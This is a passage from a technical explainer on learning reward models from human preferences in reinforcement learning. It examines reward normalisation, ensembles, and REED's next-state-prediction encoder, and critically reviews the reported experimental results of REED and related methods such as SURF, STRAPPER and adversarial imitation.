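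Normalising the rewards to an average of zero removes such shifts, and fixing their standard deviation prevents similar changes in scale. Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation to 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they found by experiment, and recomputed the normalisation every 100,000 steps. They said the choice of standard deviation was important for stable training because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards.

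Soft actor-critic shows one reason for this sensitivity. It weighs value against randomness, and its ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness counts. If $\alpha = 1$ and two actions differ in value by 1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards doubles the difference and raises this to 88%, although the actions' relative merits haven't changed. So if a reward model's scale drifts upwards, the policy explores less.

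Normalisation can itself shift the reward, because the average it subtracts depends on the sample. Ibarz and colleagues computed this average over the labelled clips. Suppose the predicted reward on those clips averages 0.2 per step before a labelling session, and a batch of new clips showing better play raises the average to 0.5. Normalisation now subtracts another 0.3 from the reward of every transition, even if the reward model's raw predictions have not changed. Normalising over a fixed set of reference transitions would avoid this shift.

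### Averaging several reward models

A reward model's predictions also depend on random factors in training, such as its initial weights. Averaging several models reduces this effect. In the two-weight Walker, three models might start with random weights on speed of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average is about 0.03, closer to zero than any of the three.

If each of three models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

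$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{3}\right).$$

If the three reward models' errors were independent, averaging their outputs would cut the error variance to a third. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the variance falls only to two-thirds, and averaging does not reduce errors that all three models share. For example, if speed and uprightness rise together in the labelled clips, every model can mistakenly learn to prefer speed.

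Christiano and colleagues trained each model on its own random resample of the labels, which makes the errors less alike. They normalised each model's output before averaging, so that a model with unusually large predictions could not dominate. They also tested a single model without an ensemble, but that variant had to choose its queries at random because it had no disagreement to measure. The fair comparison is with another of their variants, which kept the ensemble but also chose queries at random. They plotted both without discussing the difference. In any case, the plots show the policy's performance and not how much the rewards changed. (Direct measurements of reward variance come later, with the tests of REED.)

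Ibarz and colleagues found that using an ensemble to choose queries slowed reward-model updates without improving on random selection.

### When does joint learning settle down?

If the reward changes in small enough steps, the value estimates can stay close to the correct values. Suppose the reward of the self-returning action falls from 1 to 0 by 0.0001 per backup instead of all at once. Each change lowers the correct value by 0.01, and each backup removes 1% of the critic's current error. These effects balance when the error is about 1, so the estimate stays within about 1 of the correct value throughout, compared with an error of 100 after the sudden change.

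Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, prove a general result built on the same balance. Their method fits a reward model with parameters $\theta$ to preferences and to demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. It maximises

$$L(\theta) = w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(\theta),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for the current reward, $L_1$ measures how well that policy explains the demonstrations, $L_2$ measures how well the reward explains the preferences, and $w_1$ sets the weight of the demonstrations. "Best" here means earning the most reward after a penalty for straying from an initial policy.

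Each iteration first improves the policy on the current reward, then samples a demonstration, a trajectory from the improved policy and a labelled preference pair. The reward update raises the reward of the demonstration, lowers the reward of the policy's trajectory, and increases the reward of the pair's preferred member relative to the other. For instance, if the expert walks and the Walker still falls over, the update lowers the reward for falling.

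Let $e_k$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the value of the current policy and that of the best policy for the current reward. Li and colleagues show that

$$e_k \le \gamma\, e_{k-1} + \frac{8L_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size of the reward update and $L_r$ is the most that any single reward can change per unit of change in $\theta$. The first term is the progress from improving the policy, and the second is the ground lost because the reward has moved. Over a long run, the average gap is at most about $8L_r^2\alpha/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_r = 1$, that is 8 million times $\alpha$, so guaranteeing an average gap below 1 would take a step size of about one ten-millionth. This is a worst case, and a real system may tolerate much larger steps.

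The step size in the theorem is $\alpha_0/K^\sigma$, where $K$ is the total number of iterations and $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1. It stays constant within a run but is smaller for longer runs. With $\alpha_0 = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, a run of 10,000 iterations uses steps of 0.0001, and a run of a million uses steps of 0.00001. The reward can still change more in total over the longer run, because the number of steps multiplied by their size grows from 1 to 10. If the reward barely changed, the policy could follow it easily, but the reward might never fit the data.

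At $\sigma = 1/2$, both the policy's average lag and the average squared gradient of $L$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so making them ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations. A gradient of zero means that small changes to the reward parameters no longer improve the fit, but a better fit may still exist and the reward may still be wrong.

Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions in full:

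- **The policy update.** The proof assumes exact values for every state and action and sets the policy by an exact formula. In practice the algorithm uses an approximate method such as PPO.
- **The number of states.** The error bound for the reward grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs. If 20 numbers described a robot's state and each had ten possible levels, that would already be a factor of at least 10 billion.
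- **The reward network.** Its gradients have to stay below a fixed limit and change smoothly with the parameters. Without limits on the weights, the gradients of a multi-layer network can grow indefinitely, and the leaky ReLU units in the 2017 and 2026 reward models make them jump.
- **The environment.** Under any policy, the agent has to keep reaching every state, and its starting point has to stop mattering quickly. A policy that leaves the Walker lying still for good breaks this condition.

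An even larger difference from PEBBLE is that the demonstrations and preferences are fixed in advance. The policy affects the reward only through the demonstration term. Li and colleagues point out that if $w_1$ is zero, the problem splits into ordinary reward learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. In PEBBLE, the policy produces the clips that the labeller judges next, so $L_2$ changes with each session, and the theorem does not cover this.

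In the experiments, the joint method beat standard training on language models with up to 7 billion parameters, but its reward model also learned from demonstrations, and the standard one did not. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the extra data more than the effect of the size of the reward updates.

### Which changes are worth keeping

A reward model frozen at the start of training would be stable but would keep all its initial mistakes. The two-weight Walker initially earned 0.5 per step for standing and 0.3 for walking at 1 m/s. A new label then raised the weight on speed from −0.2 to 0.3, which raised the reward for walking to 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of walking rose from 30 to 80, while the value of standing stayed at 50. The Walker needs this large change to learn to walk.

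If the update had instead added 0.5 to both rewards, walking would again have earned 0.8, but standing would have earned 1.0. The critic would have had just as much to relearn about walking, but the policy would have kept standing. The size of a change in predicted reward therefore cannot show whether the change was worth making, and a measurement of stability means little without a check on whether the rewards have become more accurate.

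Normalising the rewards would remove the second kind of change, but it gives the reward model no information about how to score behaviour that the labels do not cover. Each refit can shift the model's predictions for such behaviour without any new evidence about it. Metcalf and colleagues proposed reducing these shifts by training the reward model on the unlabelled transitions.

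## How can a reward model learn from transitions nobody has labelled?

An unlabelled transition still records the state the Walker was in, the action it took and the state it ended up in. REED uses this record to train part of the reward model, and the labelled comparisons then determine which movements get a high reward.

### The network

Earlier reward models join the raw state and action into a single list of numbers at the input. REED's first processes them separately. Metcalf and colleagues give these sizes for the Walker:

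1. A state encoder $f_s$ turns the state $s_t$ into 20 features, $z^s_t$.
2. An action encoder $f_a$ turns the action $a_t$ into 10 features, $z^a_t$.
3. A larger network $f_{sa}$, with three layers of 256 units, combines these 30 numbers into a joint feature vector $z^{sa}_t$ of 256 numbers.
4. A reward head, which is a single linear layer, turns $z^{sa}_t$ into one number, and a final function keeps it between −1 and 1.

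The first three parts make up the encoder. To train it without labels, REED adds another linear layer, $g_d$, which predicts the features of the next state from the joint feature vector:

$$\hat z^s_{t+1} = g_d(z^{sa}_t).$$

The target is the state encoder's output for the state that followed, $z^s_{t+1} = f_s(s_{t+1})$. The state needs its own encoder because a joint encoder of states and actions could not encode the next state without the next action, which the policy chooses. The reward function would then depend on the policy, as Metcalf and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

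The layer $g_d$ is deliberately simple, so that $z^{sa}_t$ has to contain the useful information. REED takes this prediction task from self-predictive representations (SPR), a method that Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2020 to help policies learn from less data.

### Two ways to score a prediction

Before comparing the prediction with the target, REED compresses both. A linear layer $h_{\text{pro}}$ reduces the target's 20 features to five numbers, $y_{t+1} = h_{\text{pro}}(z^s_{t+1})$. The predicted features go through the same layer and then through a second one, $h_{\text{pre}}$, which gives $\hat y_{t+1}$. (The published code skips $h_{\text{pre}}$ for the contrastive loss below.)

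The distillation loss comes from SimSiam, a method for learning image features:

$$\mathcal L^{SS} = -\cos\big(\hat y_{t+1},\ \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so a perfect prediction has a loss of −1. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats the target as a constant, so the update moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse.

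The contrastive loss also requires the prediction to fit its own next state better than other predictions do:

$$\mathcal L^{C} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_{t+1}, \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1}))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k:\, s_k \neq s_{t+1}} \exp\big(\cos(y_{t+1}, \hat y_k)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\hat y_k$ is the prediction for another transition in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences between cosines affect the loss. Metcalf and colleagues use $\tau = 0.005$, which makes the effect large. If the real next state has a cosine of 0.99 with its own prediction and 0.97 with each of 20 others, the fraction is $e^4/20$, or about 2.7, and the loss is −1.0. If all the cosines are equal, the fraction is 1/20 and the loss is 3.0.

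### One feedback session, step by step

Training starts with the same kind of exploration as in PEBBLE. In each feedback session after that, the program does the following:

1. It adds the transitions in the replay buffer to the data for dynamics training.
2. It draws batches of states, actions and next states, and updates the encoder and the prediction layers on one of the two losses.
3. It copies the encoder's weights into the reward model.
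4. It picks the pairs of segments on which three such reward models disagree most, and the labeller compares them.
5. It fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
6. It relabels the replay buffer with the new rewards.

The policy and the critic then train on these rewards until the next session.

The second step takes far more computation than the fifth. For the Walker, it makes 20 passes over the data in batches of 12. Once 200,000 transitions have accumulated, each of the three encoders gets about 333,000 updates in a session that may add only five labels. Metcalf and colleagues list the extra time and computation among REED's limitations.

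The dynamics step comes before the choice of queries so that the encoder has trained on the policy's newest behaviour when the program measures disagreement. If the Walker has only just begun to lunge, three encoders that have never trained on lunges may disagree about them for arbitrary reasons. After dynamics training, more of the disagreement should come from what the labels leave undetermined. However, part of it may arise because each reward head is still fitted to the old encoder's features, and the third step has just replaced that encoder. The 2022 paper does not compare this order with the reverse.

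### Why the extra transitions might steady the reward

The 2022 paper says that REED "effectively increases the amount of data used to train the reward function", but Metcalf and colleagues clarify in a footnote that the extra transitions train only the encoder. In a run with 50 comparisons, the encoder may learn from 200,000 transitions, but the program still has only 50 answers about what the labeller wants.

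Even so, a better encoder could make the predictions steadier. Leaving out the final function that limits its range, the reward is $\hat r = w \cdot z$, where $w$ holds the weights of the reward head and $z$ is the joint feature vector. If a session changes these to $w'$ and $z'$, the predicted reward of a given transition changes by

$$w'\cdot z' - w\cdot z = (w'-w)\cdot z' + w\cdot(z'-z).$$

The first term comes from refitting the reward head. Suppose there are two features, and the labels determine the weight on the first but not the second. If a refit raises the second weight by 0.2, the predicted reward rises by 0.01 for a transition with features (1, 0.05) and by 0.6 for one with features (1, 3). Predictions therefore change less for transitions whose features resemble those of labelled ones.

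Dynamics training, in which the model learns to predict the next state, could lead it to represent similar transitions in similar ways. If two pushes from slightly different knee angles lead to almost the same stride, this training favours similar features for both. Their predicted rewards will then be similar too, so labels that cover one push also constrain the reward for the other. Metcalf and colleagues hypothesise that this is how REED helps the reward function generalise across states and actions with similar outcomes.

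The second term comes from changes to the encoder, which REED could either reduce or increase. REED fits the features to the states the policy visits now, so it should reduce abrupt changes when the policy reaches new states. But it also retrains the encoder on a larger set of transitions in every session, which can change the features even if no label has changed.

The network also does not guarantee that similar outcomes have similar features. In the Walker version, every layer between $z^{sa}_t$ and the five compared numbers is linear. The loss therefore depends on only five combinations of the 256 features, and $z^{sa}_t$ can vary in at least 251 independent directions without changing the loss. The reward head can use any of those directions. The next section covers measurements of whether REED steadies rewards in practice.

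### Why they say nothing about the goal

Two labellers could watch the same run up to its first feedback session, one wanting the Walker to go forwards and the other backwards. The states, actions and next states are identical, so the dynamics losses are too, and the program trains the same encoder for both, apart from random variation. Only the labelled comparisons can produce different rewards.

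REED assumes that labellers judge outcomes rather than individual states and actions, which Metcalf and colleagues think is likely. If they do, grouping movements by their outcomes is a good basis for learning rewards. It works less well if the labeller cares about something that hardly affects the next state, such as how much effort a push took.

### How the features can collapse

The distillation loss has a degenerate solution, called representation collapse, in which the state encoder turns every state into the same vector and the prediction layers always output that vector. Every prediction is then perfect and the loss reaches its minimum of −1, but the features contain no information about the state, so the reward head cannot use them to tell states apart. SimSiam relies on the stop-gradient to avoid collapse, although the degenerate solution still exists.

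Near-identical observations make collapse more likely because a network can score well while predicting very little. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, Metcalf and colleagues found that the states in the replay buffer had an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with one another. For vectors of equal length with that similarity, the best constant guess has an average cosine of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, with the right answer. If an encoder preserved these similarities, modelling the arm's movement could lower the loss by only about 0.05 compared with that guess. For camera images, the average similarity was 0.7, so the loss could fall by about 0.16.

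The distillation version often collapsed on Meta-World states, but Metcalf and colleagues saw no collapse with images. In 2022 they suggested that the degenerate solution was a network that passed each state through unchanged, which works when the next state is almost the same. In 2024 they instead described an encoder that gives every state the same features and ignores the action. In both cases, the action has no effect on the prediction.

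The contrastive loss is high for a constant encoder, because all the cosines are then equal. But a Meta-World state includes the position of the goal, which differs between episodes. Metcalf and colleagues noted that a network can therefore match a prediction to the right next state largely by comparing goal positions, without learning how the arm moves.

Metcalf and colleagues made other adjustments for slow movement. For Meta-World images, they had the network predict five steps ahead instead of one. For Sweep Into, a difficult task, they ran the dynamics training only once every five reward model updates, because more frequent training overfitted the dynamics task and made the preference predictions less accurate. A policy that learns slowly causes a similar problem by filling the buffer with near-duplicates, so the number of transitions is a poor guide to how much an encoder can learn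 from them.

### Other targets for unlabelled data

REED trains the reward model's features on unlabelled data but does not give those data a reward target. Three other approaches assign reward targets to unlabelled data, and each needs a substitute for the labeller's judgement.

| Approach | What the program trains on | Where the judgement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| REED | The features of the next state | Labelled comparisons only |
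| Pseudo-labels | A guessed answer for each unlabelled pair | The reward model's own predictions |
| Zero rewards | A reward of zero for each early transition | An assumption that the early behaviour is poor |
| Adversarial imitation | A label of "policy" or "expert" for each transition | Demonstrations by an expert |

### Guessing the labeller's answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses the reward model to label some of the data. The program draws unlabelled pairs of segments, and the reward model predicts which segment in each pair the labeller would prefer. If the prediction is confident enough, the program adds it to the training data as a pseudo-label, as though the labeller had given that answer.

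Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, ran SURF with a confidence threshold of 0.99 and four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 requires the two segments' predicted reward sums to differ by about 4.6, or 0.09 per step in a 50-step segment. This confidence depends on the scale of the rewards, which a perfectly consistent labeller's answers do not determine. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so SURF discards the pair. If the reward model's outputs grow fivefold, the same pair reaches 0.993 and receives a pseudo-label without any new evidence.

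The two-weight Walker shows how pseudo-labels can entrench a mistake. After the early labels, its reward model gave 0.5 per step for standing and 0.3 for walking. Over 50 steps these add up to 25 and 15, so the model is almost certain that the labeller prefers standing, and the pair easily passes the threshold for a pseudo-label. The labeller then sees such a pair for the first time and picks walking. If the training data also contain four older pseudo-labels for standing, the best fit gives an 80% probability that the labeller prefers standing. The weight on speed is then about −0.03, so walking still earns less than standing. Recomputing the pseudo-labels after each correction would reduce the problem, much as relabelling does for stored rewards.

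*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) does recompute them. It trains a teacher model on the labelled pairs and uses it to label many more unlabelled ones. A student model trains on both sets and then becomes the next teacher. Many methods of this kind also use consistency regularisation, which slightly alters the input and trains the model to give the same answer. *STRAPPER* alters the input by multiplying the state by a random factor between 0.995 and 1.005.

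Kang and colleagues argue that training a student reward model on a teacher's labels can go wrong because a small difference sometimes reverses a preference. A labeller may prefer a car that drives straight to one that weaves, unless the straight-driving car hits a pedestrian. That drive may be almost identical to a safe straight drive except for the fatal step. They call this the similarity trap. An uncertain teacher tends to label such a pair as a tie, and the student then learns to ignore the step that mattered.

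To counter this, they subtract a second loss from the usual one. It pairs each comparison with the label of another comparison drawn at random:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{peer}} = \mathbb E\big[\ell(P_n, y_n)\big] - \mathbb E\big[\ell(P_n, y_m)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $P_n$ is the model's prediction for pair $n$, $y_n$ is that pair's label and $y_m$ is the label of an unrelated pair. Since $y_m$ carries no information about pair $n$, the second term discourages the model from fitting labels that have nothing to do with the pair.

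This pushes the model towards confident answers, as Kang and colleagues intend. But it does so whether or not the answers are right. If the labels favour the first and second segments equally often overall, and the label gives the first segment a probability of $q$, the loss for that pair simplifies to

$$\left(q - \tfrac12\right)\log\frac{1-P}{P},$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for the first segment. For any $q$ above one half, this falls without limit as $P$ approaches 1. A teacher that leans only slightly towards the wrong segment, with $q = 0.51$, therefore pushes the student towards certainty.

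In experiments with scripted labellers and three runs per method, STRAPPER matched or beat the other methods at handling objects, where small errors can be decisive. The extra term worsened performance on the Walker and a four-legged robot, which Kang and colleagues attribute partly to reduced exploration. However, STRAPPER did better than PEBBLE and the other pseudo-label methods on the Walker when the labeller made mistakes. These experiments measured the policy's performance, so they do not show how often the pseudo-labels were wrong or how much the rewards changed.

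### Giving poor behaviour a reward of zero

Muslimani and Taylor observe that random behaviour is almost always bad, so they collect 50,000 transitions from a random policy and label each with the lowest reward the task allows, usually zero. They train the reward model on these labels, by minimising the squared error, before any comparisons exist. They also put the transitions in the agent's replay buffer and let the agent act and learn for a while, so that the labeller's first comparisons concern new behaviour instead of more random behaviour.

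Unlike next-state prediction, these labels carry information about the goal, because they mark a particular kind of behaviour as bad. They also give the rewards a zero point from the start, which comparisons between equally long segments cannot do. But they provide little information about behaviour that random actions never produce. If the Walker's speed is always zero in the random data, the squared error has no gradient on the weight for speed, just as the early comparisons had none.

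Muslimani and Taylor added this step to four preference-learning methods and tested each on nine tasks, with five runs per condition. It significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never significantly worsened either. On the Walker with 100 comparisons, it raised PEBBLE's average final return from 174 to 490, out of a possible 1,000. The methods without the step had access to the same random transitions, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain.

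Several further experiments changed one part of the method:

- **Relabelling.** If the zeros in the replay buffer stayed fixed, instead of changing whenever the reward model did, performance on the Walker suffered. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the errors in the zero labels then persist for the whole run. (The labeller in this test rated single segments instead of comparing two.)
- **Data quality.** Giving zeros to transitions from a fully trained policy made the method fail on Cheetah-run, a running task. The reward model had learned that good running was worthless.
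- **Real transitions.** Replacing the random policy's transitions with random numbers led to significantly worse final performance. The benefit therefore does not come only from training the network to output zero.
- **The replay buffer alone.** Storing the zero-labelled transitions for the agent, without first training the reward model on them, gave an average final return of only 104 on the Walker.

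The poor data can also come from a partly trained policy for a related task. In three tests, such transitions worked about as well as those from a random policy. The partly trained policies had reached 15–20% of a fully trained policy's score on their own tasks, so their behaviour was still mostly poor.

The data-quality result shows why this method cannot label everything the policy does as zero. Zero is a good approximation at the start of training but gets worse as the policy improves. Muslimani and Taylor train the reward model on the zeros only before the main loop begins, and the method has no comparable target for later transitions.

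### When every policy transition is a negative example

Adversarial imitation learning uses expert demonstrations to give every later transition a target. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced an approach in which a discriminator network learns to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's. The policy earns reward for transitions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. The discriminator is trained with every policy transition as a negative example, however good the transition is.

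If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both kinds of data, its ideal output is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{E}(s,a) + d^{\pi}(s,a)},$$

where $d^E$ and $d^\pi$ are the occupancy distributions of the expert and the policy, here as shares of all their steps. One common way to turn this into a reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

This formula depends on the policy's own behaviour, so the reward must change as the policy learns. Suppose a particular stride makes up 10% of the expert's steps. While it makes up 0.1% of the policy's steps, its reward is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. The reward falls to 0 when the policy uses the stride as often as the expert does, and to about −0.7 when the policy uses it twice as often, even though neither the stride nor the expert's use of it has changed. A policy that matched the expert everywhere would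 receive a reward of 0 for everything it did.

REED and adversarial imitation both train a network on all the transitions that the policy produces, but in adversarial imitation this training makes the reward non-stationary. Whether training on all transitions stabilises a reward therefore depends on what the network learns to predict about them.

Ibarz and colleagues used a limited form of the idea in their Atari experiments and describe it as closely related to Ho and Ermon's method. The program paired clips from the agent's earliest play with clips from an expert's recordings and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This produced two extra comparisons for each label in the first batch. The program never automatically labelled later play as worse, so the automatic labels did not keep pushing rewards down as the agent improved. They helped in three games that are hard to explore,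 but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert played poorly.

### A null result in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues gained little from training their Atari reward model on unlabelled data in addition to labelled data. They also tried two other ways of giving a reward model better features without more labels, and neither brought a significant improvement. One was to start from image-processing layers that had already been trained, and the other was to share weights between the reward model and the policy. Sharing weights is especially relevant because the policy's network learns from far more transitions than the labeller sees.

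These results weaken any general claim that more unlabelled experience improves a reward model. They count less against REED itself, because next-state prediction is not on the list and the Atari reward model took only the screen image as input, without the action.

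## Does exposure to all transitions make reward estimates more stable?

Metcalf and colleagues measured reward stability directly in one experiment, on two simulated robots. When labels were scarce, REED's predicted rewards varied less across updates than PEBBLE's. With 500 or more labels, the two methods differed little. REED led to much better policies on walking and running tasks, but the gains in performance did not closely follow the gains in stability. The experiments did not separate the effect of exposure to all transitions from the effect of learning to predict the next state.

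### The variance test

The 2022 paper mentions stability results but does not show any, and lists stability among the next steps. The measurements appeared in an appendix to the later paper. Metcalf and colleagues trained the Walker and the four-legged Quadruped with PEBBLE alone and with PEBBLE plus REED's distillation loss. They ran each condition ten times, at several label budgets and with several simulated labellers, some of which made mistakes.

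As the reward model changed, they followed its prediction for each transition in the replay buffer. If $\hat r_k$ is the reward model after update $k$, and there are $K$ updates, the variance for one transition is

$$v(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat r_k(s,a) - \bar r(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar r(s,a)$ is the average of the $K$ predictions. A lunge with a reward of 0.3 after one update and −0.1 after the next has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.04. Metcalf and colleagues expected a lower variance to mean a less non-stationary reward, and therefore a better policy.

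REED had the lower variance at the small budgets, and the researchers concluded that stability "partially" explains its better policies. They plotted the result but gave no values in the text and no significance test, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They did not run this comparison with the contrastive loss.

Retraining the encoder in every session can itself change the rewards, but at small budgets REED apparently removed more instability than this retraining caused.

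However, the two variances come from different behaviour, because each method fills its own replay buffer and, with 50 labels, the Walker learned far more with REED than with PEBBLE. A buffer full of similar strides might have steadier rewards than one full of varied falls, even under the same reward model. Scoring one shared set of transitions with both reward models would avoid this problem.

REED's network also differs from PEBBLE's. Metcalf and colleagues tested whether REED's network alone improves the policy, but not whether it alone lowers the variance.

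It is also unclear what the plot shows. The appendix defines the variance across updates, but then describes the plot as showing the mean and standard deviation of the predictions at each update, over ten runs. The spread between runs could be large even if rewards were perfectly steady within each run, because the runs could have different zero points.

### How much the policies improved

Metcalf and colleagues compared each PEBBLE policy with one that soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They divided the true reward earned by the first policy by that earned by the second, throughout training, and averaged the ratios. The result, a share of ground-truth performance, depends on how quickly the policy learns as well as how good it finally is. These are the shares with a labeller who makes no mistakes, averaged over ten runs:

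| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main table differs for the Quadruped with 50 labels, listing 0.31 for contrastive REED and 0.83 for a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net. The conference version has the same entries. But the 2022 paper and the later paper's abstract both report 0.83 for REED, so the main table is probably wrong. Its figures for three rival methods on the Quadruped with 500 labels also match the 2022 figures for a different set of methods, which suggests a copying error.

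The abstract also claims that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. That holds for the Quadruped, where both versions of REED with 50 labels beat PEBBLE with 500. On the Walker, REED falls slightly short (0.66 against 0.74), and on Cheetah-run the gap is larger (0.70 against 0.86).

The results with 50 labels do not support another claim, that REED helps especially when some labels are wrong, for the two walking robots. When the labeller got one answer in ten wrong, REED raised the Quadruped's share only from 0.40 to 0.47 with the distillation loss and to 0.49 with the contrastive loss. On the Walker, both versions doubled the share from 0.22 to 0.44, but this was still a smaller gain than with correct labels.

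REED was less reliable with PrefPPO, the on-policy baseline. On the Quadruped with 50 labels, it raised PrefPPO's share from 0.68 to 0.90 with distillation and 1.2 with the contrastive loss. But on the Walker with 200 labels, the share fell from 0.93 to 0.78 and 0.81 respectively, and on Cheetah-run with 50 labels, from 0.50 to 0.44 and 0.47. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to a lack of variety in the buffer when the policy learns slowly. If so, exposure to every transition helps only when the policy behaves in varied enough ways.

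The results for Meta-World's robot arm were also mixed. With positions as input, Metcalf and colleagues reported no scores for the distillation version because it collapsed. With 2,500 labels, the contrastive version raised PEBBLE's share from 0.37 to 0.49 on Button Press and from 0.15 to 0.21 on Sweep Into. Given the spread between runs, each gain is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain it. With 20,000 labels, REED did slightly worse than PEBBLE on both tasks.

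These collapses affect the overall averages. In the main table, distillation REED averages 0.47 across ten combinations of task and budget, against 0.46 for PEBBLE. The 0.47 is roughly the average when the four collapsed combinations count as zero. With camera images, both versions of REED had a higher average share than PEBBLE on all six Meta-World tasks. On Button Press, PEBBLE averaged 0.24, compared with 0.41 for REED with distillation and 0.35 for REED with the contrastive loss.

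### Is the new network responsible?

To test the network, Metcalf and colleagues put it into PEBBLE without the next-state prediction. The smallest budgets they tried were 250 labels for the walking robots and 2,500 for the arm:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with the new network | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
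| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The new network alone did not help the walking robots, so REED's gains there must come from the extra training. On both arm tasks, however, the new network accounts for all of REED's gain. Adding next-state prediction may even have made the arm policies worse, although the differences between the last two columns are small relative to the spread between runs.

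Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the network does not meaningfully affect performance. That fits the walking-robot results well, but the Meta-World results contradict it. Those results therefore give little support to the idea that training on all transitions improves a reward model.

### Exposure without dynamics

Another control comes closer to testing exposure itself. It trains the reward model's state encoder on all the images in the buffer, without using actions or next states. It makes an altered copy of each image, mainly by cropping and resizing, and trains the encoder to give the original and the copy similar features. The control uses the new network and the distillation loss.

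For the Walker with 50 labels, adding the image task left PEBBLE's share at 0.06, compared with 0.18 for distillation REED and 0.28 for contrastive REED. Metcalf and colleagues infer that the gains come from encoding the environment's dynamics rather than from an extra task that trains on all of the policy's experience. This counts against the idea that exposure alone explains the better policies, although they had hypothesized that exposure makes the rewards more stable.

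With more labels, the image task often helped. With 1,000 labels, it raised the Walker's share from 0.11 to 0.46, still below the 0.68 and 0.61 for the two versions of REED. For the Quadruped with 500 labels, it raised the share from 0.23 to 0.68, close to REED's 0.71 and 0.73. On Cheetah-run with 250 labels, it reached 0.14, the same as contrastive REED and twice the share for distillation REED. The Cheetah-run result contradicts the paper's claim that REED always beats the image task. Training on all the images can evidently help without predicting what happens next.

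The control also differs from REED in ways that could put it at a disadvantage. It trains only the features of the state, while REED also trains the part of the network that combines state and action. Its learning rate for the extra task is half of REED's. Cropping and resizing change the robot's apparent size and position, so the task favours features that ignore them, even though the Walker's height above the ground is relevant to whether it is walking well. A different task using the same images might have done better.

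SURF trains on unlabelled clips by guessing preferences for them. In the runs by Metcalf and colleagues with the robots' positions and speeds as input, the Walker's share with 50 labels was 0.21 for PEBBLE, 0.47 for SURF and 0.66 for distillation REED. This supports the view that the choice of training task matters as well as the amount of data, though SURF also alters the labelled clips, so the unlabelled data may not explain all of its gain over PEBBLE.

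None of these comparisons includes reward variance, so although they can help explain why policies improved, they cannot show whether the image task or the guessed preferences would stabilize the rewards as much as next-state prediction does.

### What variance leaves out

The variance test treats every change in a predicted reward as instability. Suppose a reward model predicts rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for three transitions, and a new reward model predicts different rewards for them. The table shows the average variance of the two sets of predictions in four cases.

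| Rewards before | Rewards after | Average variance | Preferences between equally long segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 5.1, 5.5, 5.9 | 6.25 | Unchanged |
| −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.25 | Unchanged |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.11 | Reversed |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | Always a tie |

Adding 5 to every reward gives almost 60 times the variance of reversing the preferences. The first row could not occur in these experiments, because both reward networks keep each reward between −1 and 1, so the variance of a single transition cannot exceed 1. But the harmless shift in the second row stays within those limits and still has more than twice the variance of the reversal.

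The last row describes a reward model that is perfectly stable but useless. A collapsed encoder could produce something close to it, so a variance test on Meta-World might make a failed reward model look very stable. The walking tasks in the actual test did not have this problem, since the policies clearly learned something from the rewards.

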